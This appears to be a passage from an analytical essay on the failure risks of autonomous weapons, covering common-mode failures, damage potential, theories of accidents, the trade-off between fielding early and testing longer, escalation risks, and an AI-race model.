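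An army could divide the fleet among five models, each with its own flaw and its own 1 percent chance of failing on a given day. If the flaws are independent, the chance of losing all 1,000 drones falls to one in 10 billion, but the chance of losing at least 200 rises to about 5 percent. Developers would also have to train and test five models instead of one.

Ordinary software can cause common-mode failures too. Scharre cites a retired general's account of eight F-22 fighters whose onboard computers all shut down when they crossed the International Date Line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Testing had not revealed the fault, even though the line's location was well known.

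Scharre argues that people are safer in this respect because thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to all make the same mistake in exactly the same way. This is largely right, although soldiers with the same training share some habits. The Patriot crews of 2003, for example, had all learned to trust the computer and fire early.

### The harm before anyone can stop it

Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the damage that a faulty system can do before a person corrects it. For a weapon, this depends on its warhead and surroundings, how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel, and how long people take to notice the fault and intervene.

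He compares four anti-radar weapons that could use the same sensor and software. HARM is a missile that a crew fires at a known or likely radar, and it flies for about four and a half minutes. Harpy is a loitering munition that searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If the software mistakes friendly radars for enemy ones, Harpy has over 30 times as long as HARM to find a friendly radar, although it can destroy only one. The other two weapons are hypothetical drones that carry several missiles and return to base. One requires a person to approve each target, so its crew can stop the attacks after the first mistake. The other selects targets without approval and could keep attacking until it ran out of missiles.

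The same error can lead to many more wrong attacks in some systems than in others. Suppose 50 drones with four missiles each start attacking friendly radars, and each drone fires one missile every ten minutes. If operators take 20 minutes to recognise the problem and recall the drones, the drones will make about 100 wrong attacks. If the drones have no radio and so can't be recalled, they will make 200. If a person has to approve each attack, commanders may halt the rest after a few mistakes, provided that the people approving the attacks find out what the missiles hit.

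A person who can in theory intervene may have too little time to do so. Scharre gives the example of an inattentive passenger who is supposed to grab the steering wheel of a self-driving car at motorway speed. He also notes that crews of existing defensive weapons can switch them off by hand because the crews are on the same ship or base as the weapons. Someone supervising a distant drone has to stop it through software, which may have failed or come under enemy control.

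Designers also have to decide what a drone will do when it loses contact with its operators. In Scharre's terms, a fail-safe drone attacks only targets that people have already approved, a fail-dangerous one may also defend itself, and a fail-deadly one may attack new targets. Nobody can stop a fail-deadly drone that picks the wrong target, but jamming encourages armies to choose this design because a drone that stops attacking when it loses its link is easy to defeat.

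### Three accounts of why accidents happen

Whether armies can reduce these risks depends on what causes accidents. In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are built into systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that one failure quickly causes the next. Organisations find it hard to handle both because tight coupling calls for central control, as there is little time to improvise, while complexity calls for decisions by people on the spot who understand what is happening.

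His main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut down two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown this. A pressure valve then stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the open one after two hours and 20 minutes.

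Each of these faults was simple, but designers can't check every combination of parts. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible groups of three. Scharre applies the theory to weapons and notes that even very rigorous testing leaves 0.1 to 0.5 errors per 1,000 lines of code. At that rate, the F-35 fighter's more than 20 million lines would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. The theory persuasively explains why surprises continue, but the claim that an accident will happen eventually is true of any system with a failure rate above zero, and a commander can't use it to judge whether to expect one next week or in 50 years.

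Scholars of high-reliability organisations reply that some groups run dangerous systems with very few accidents. Their members are well trained, defer to whoever has the most expertise, and study near misses. The US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. After the loss of the *Thresher* in 1963, it created SUBSAFE, a programme that checks design, materials, construction and testing. By 2003 it had lost no submarines certified under the programme. At the earlier rate, it would have lost about 13 submarines in those 40 years. Better technology may explain part of the change, but probably not all of it.

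Scharre doubts that many armies could apply such discipline to autonomous weapons. Even organisations with strong reasons to be careful have lapses. In 2007 an American bomber flew between two bases with six nuclear weapons that its crew did not know were on board. A submarine force also knows when it has lost a submarine, but a drone unit may never learn that it hit the wrong car, and so may be unable to study the mistake.

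In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) looks further back, to the contracts and early designs. The American military has typically developed software in a fixed sequence of requirements, design, coding and testing. Soldiers try the product near the end, when basic changes are expensive. Ding argues that this approach leads to confusing screens, leaves developers unaware of how crews will use the system, and makes known faults hard to fix.

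He applies all three theories to the *Vincennes* and Patriot shootdowns and to the destroyer *John S. McCain*, which collided with an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca in 2017, killing ten sailors. The ship's new steering system let several stations take control and replaced mechanical throttles with touch screens. The Navy had not consulted its own experts on how people use equipment, and the crews it surveyed after the accident overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. But the crew was also badly trained on the system and acutely tired, which fits the high-reliability account. Perrow's account fits too, since a complicated ship was sailing in a crowded strait.

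Ding is most convincing about faults that people knew about beforehand. In the 1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer working on Aegis, had argued for a display showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, which the *Vincennes* crew later got wrong. Operational tests had also shown that the Patriot confused aircraft with missiles. But Ding acknowledges that the false missile track that led to the F/A-18's loss was much harder to foresee.

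He offers the 2021 evacuation of Kabul as a contrast. An Air Force software team called Kessel Run had built the flight-planning tool, and when the number of flights overloaded it, engineers talking directly to its users fixed it within 12 hours. This shows that close contact can speed up repairs, but the evacuation was a single 17-day operation. Because the sequential method was normal in American military programmes, an investigator would find that most systems involved in accidents were developed that way, as were most systems that worked. A stronger test would compare similar systems developed in different ways.

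The three accounts lead to different expectations about learning. If Perrow is right, the failure rate will level off above zero however hard people work. If the high-reliability scholars are right, the level depends on the unit, so two armies with the same drone could have very different failure rates. On Ding's account, a contract signed years earlier may already have determined which mistakes engineers can realistically correct. Early autonomous weapons probably give all three some support. Developers can retrain a recogniser faster than they could redesign Aegis, which eases the problem Ding described. But each quick update can interact with the rest of the system in a new way, which is the problem Perrow described.

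### The comparison with soldiers

*AI and Autonomy in War* (Lewis, 2018), written for CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, was more reassuring. Lewis examined common fears that military AI will destroy humanity, break the law, leave nobody accountable or fail to distinguish soldiers from civilians. He judged the operational risk from them to be low, because some depended on a general AI with a will of its own, which did not exist, and others left out the commanders, rules and procedures that surround any weapon.

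Lewis compares the public debate to BP, which told employees to put lids on their coffee cups while walking and then lost the Deepwater Horizon oil rig. He thinks armies are overlooking more ordinary dangers, such as inadequate testing and training, which can lead to civilian deaths if nobody addresses them. Ding and Scharre make a similar argument. Lewis also warns that AI could make it harder to know why an army attacked someone.

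Lewis expected military AI to consist of narrow programs for specific tasks, but American forces now use a general-purpose language model in Maven. Such a model doesn't have a will of its own either, but certifying it only for the situations it can handle is harder. That certification was Lewis's main safeguard against attacks on civilians.

Lewis favours a standard proposed by the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, under which a machine should pose less risk to civilians than a human soldier would. The standard is sensible because soldiers also kill civilians by mistake, as they did in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria and Yemen. Applying it requires an error rate for soldiers doing the same task, and armies rarely publish one. Analysts did better than Maven in the Pentagon's older comparison, but that comparison covers only identifying objects in images.

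Even a lower error rate per decision could be misleading, because a program that reviews far more targets can still make more mistakes in total. If the program also repeats the same mistake everywhere, an army that meets the standard on an average day could still fail it disastrously on a bad one.

People and software can also check each other. The American C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar rounds, automatically marks the airspace around friendly aircraft as off limits, and a person then confirms each target. Software is better at tracking many aircraft at once, while a person can notice things the system's designers didn't expect. Scharre prefers this arrangement wherever there is time for it, though it works only if the person actually checks each target.

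### Fielding early or testing longer

An army at war has strong reasons to use imperfect weapons, because people can die during delays and enemy jamming may make the tested version obsolete. According to Steckler, Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve an uncrewed system before 2022 and now sometimes takes as little as two weeks. A Ukrainian soldier told him, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it."

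Suppose an army can use a new drone now or test it for three more months. In this invented example, the drone would fly 1,000 missions a month, hit its target in 30 percent of them and attack the wrong object in 2 percent. Using it now would produce 900 hits and 60 wrong attacks over the three months, or 15 hits for each wrong attack. If the army would otherwise use piloted drones, it should count only the hits and wrong attacks beyond what those drones would produce.

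Advocates of early use also cite the experience it provides, but it deserves credit only for revealing faults that tests would have missed or found later. Three months of testing might reveal many of the same faults as early use, without killing anyone. War may reveal many others, but the army will learn from them only if it recovers recordings.

Steckler suggests matching the testing to the system. Next-generation fighters probably need years of evaluation, while soldiers can try cheap, software-driven drones in the field and developers can update them quickly. A fighter's faults are expensive to repair once hundreds of aircraft are in service, but an army can throw away a bad batch of drones.

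But a weapon's price is a poor guide to the harm it can do. A $1,000 drone that hits a market can kill as many people as an expensive one. Steckler partly recognises this. He says the Ukrainian approach works for cheap drones that people operate, but he expects less tolerance for unreliability as weapons become more autonomous. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, so even a country fighting for survival still relies on people to fly drones.

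Skipping tests to field equipment sooner may also save little time, because the equipment can malfunction or commanders can refuse to use it. The US military rushed the M-16 rifle to Vietnam, where it often malfunctioned, and issued untested body armour in the early 2000s. Steckler blames limited initial testing for the poor performance in Ukraine of the Switchblade, an American loitering munition that costs about $100,000. During fighting with the Houthis in 2024, the captain of an American warship postponed an AI software update because he was unsure about using it in combat.

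### Who bears the error

Whether 15 hits justify one wrong attack depends on what the drone attacks by mistake. If it dives on a burnt-out tank, the loss is one drone. The army that chose to field it bears that loss and, if it has video, can learn from the mistake. Early fielding makes good sense in this case, although the enemy may also learn something from a drone that crashes intact.

An attack on a friendly unit is much more serious. A commander might still accept some risk to troops if the weapon seems likely to save more of them than it kills, as armies do with artillery. The army also has a strong reason to investigate because the victims are its own soldiers. But soldiers attacked by their own drones may stop trusting them, and nearby units may switch off identification equipment or radios that they think attract attacks. The army should at least test the drone around its own vehicles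 and first deploy it in areas where it has no vehicles.

Civilians gain little or nothing from the army's faster learning, and nobody asks them whether they accept the risk. Simpson and Müller argue that an army may not protect itself by shifting risk onto the population around it. The law of armed conflict also requires attackers to distinguish civilians from military targets, so a commander cannot justify civilian deaths simply by the number of targets hit. The army also learns least from mistakes that harm civilians, because survivors often have no way to report a mistake to the people who could correct it. This is a strong argument for testing the weapon longer, or for using it only where there are very few civilians, such as at sea.

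In a crisis between nuclear powers, even one mistake may be unacceptable. A reusable drone can patrol before a war begins, so Scharre warns that a commander who sends out an armed, fully autonomous one may be delegating the decision to start the fighting. Better target recognition would not prevent this, because the drone could correctly identify an enemy radar and still attack it when no political leader wanted a war.

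Each side's software could also react to the other's. In May 2010, automated trading contributed to the Dow Jones share index falling nearly 10 percent within minutes. American regulators later expanded the use of circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices drop too quickly. Scharre fears a "flash war", in which weapons respond to each other's attacks faster than leaders can understand them, with no regulator able to halt the fighting.

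False alarms are especially dangerous in nuclear warning systems because real attacks are so rare that most alarms are likely to be false. In 1983 a Soviet system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real first strike would involve far more and reported a malfunction. He was right, since the system had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. An automatic system would have responded to five missiles however its designers had programmed it to.

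Scholars disagree about how likely an accident is to start a war. The political scientist Dan Reiter argued in 1995 that pre-emptive wars almost never happen. The false alarms of the Cold War did not lead to war either, perhaps partly because people had a few minutes to doubt the machines. Past restraint is weaker evidence about a crisis in which weapons fire before anyone can doubt them.

### Races and untried weapons

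Each side may want to test longer but fear that the other will field its weapons first. Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the navy, argued in *Technology Roulette* (2018) that technological superiority is not the same as security. Complex new systems will have accidents, which deterrence can't prevent, and as the systems spread, states with lower safety standards will acquire them.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race of this kind in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI works without a disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to its rival, where *e* measures their enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to both. If two teams know each other's capabilities and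 the leader is ahead by *Δ*, its safety level is

*s* = *Δ* / *e*

up to a maximum of 1. If the leader took more precautions, its rival would do better by cutting its own and overtaking. With a lead of 0.3 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If *e* is 0.5, it falls to 40 percent.

The model describes a race to a single, decisive AI, so it fits cheap drones poorly. No army wins a war by fielding the first drone, and a bad drone mostly harms its users and the people near it, so each army has its own reason to be careful. The model fits better where one side's mistake could ruin both, as with software that warns of a nuclear attack.

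Mistaken beliefs about a rival can also raise the risk of disaster. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 but thinks its lead is only 0.1. With complete enmity, it will reduce its safety level to 0.1 to stay ahead, and the chance of disaster will rise from 70 to 90 percent.

Governments and companies make such mistakes easy because they often advertise weapons before they work. In 2023 the Pentagon promised that its Replicator programme would deliver several thousand autonomous systems within two years, but it had delivered only hundreds by the deadline in August 2025. A rival that believed the announcement might have rushed its own systems into service to match a fleet far larger than the real one. In January 2026 the head of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes guidance modules for drones, called the state of drone swarming "overstated".

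Commanders can overestimate their own systems too. After the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one, but it lost *Columbia* fewer than 100 missions after *Challenger*. A general who hears only a similarly optimistic estimate may plan an offensive around an untried weapon and discover its real failure rate after the attack has begun.
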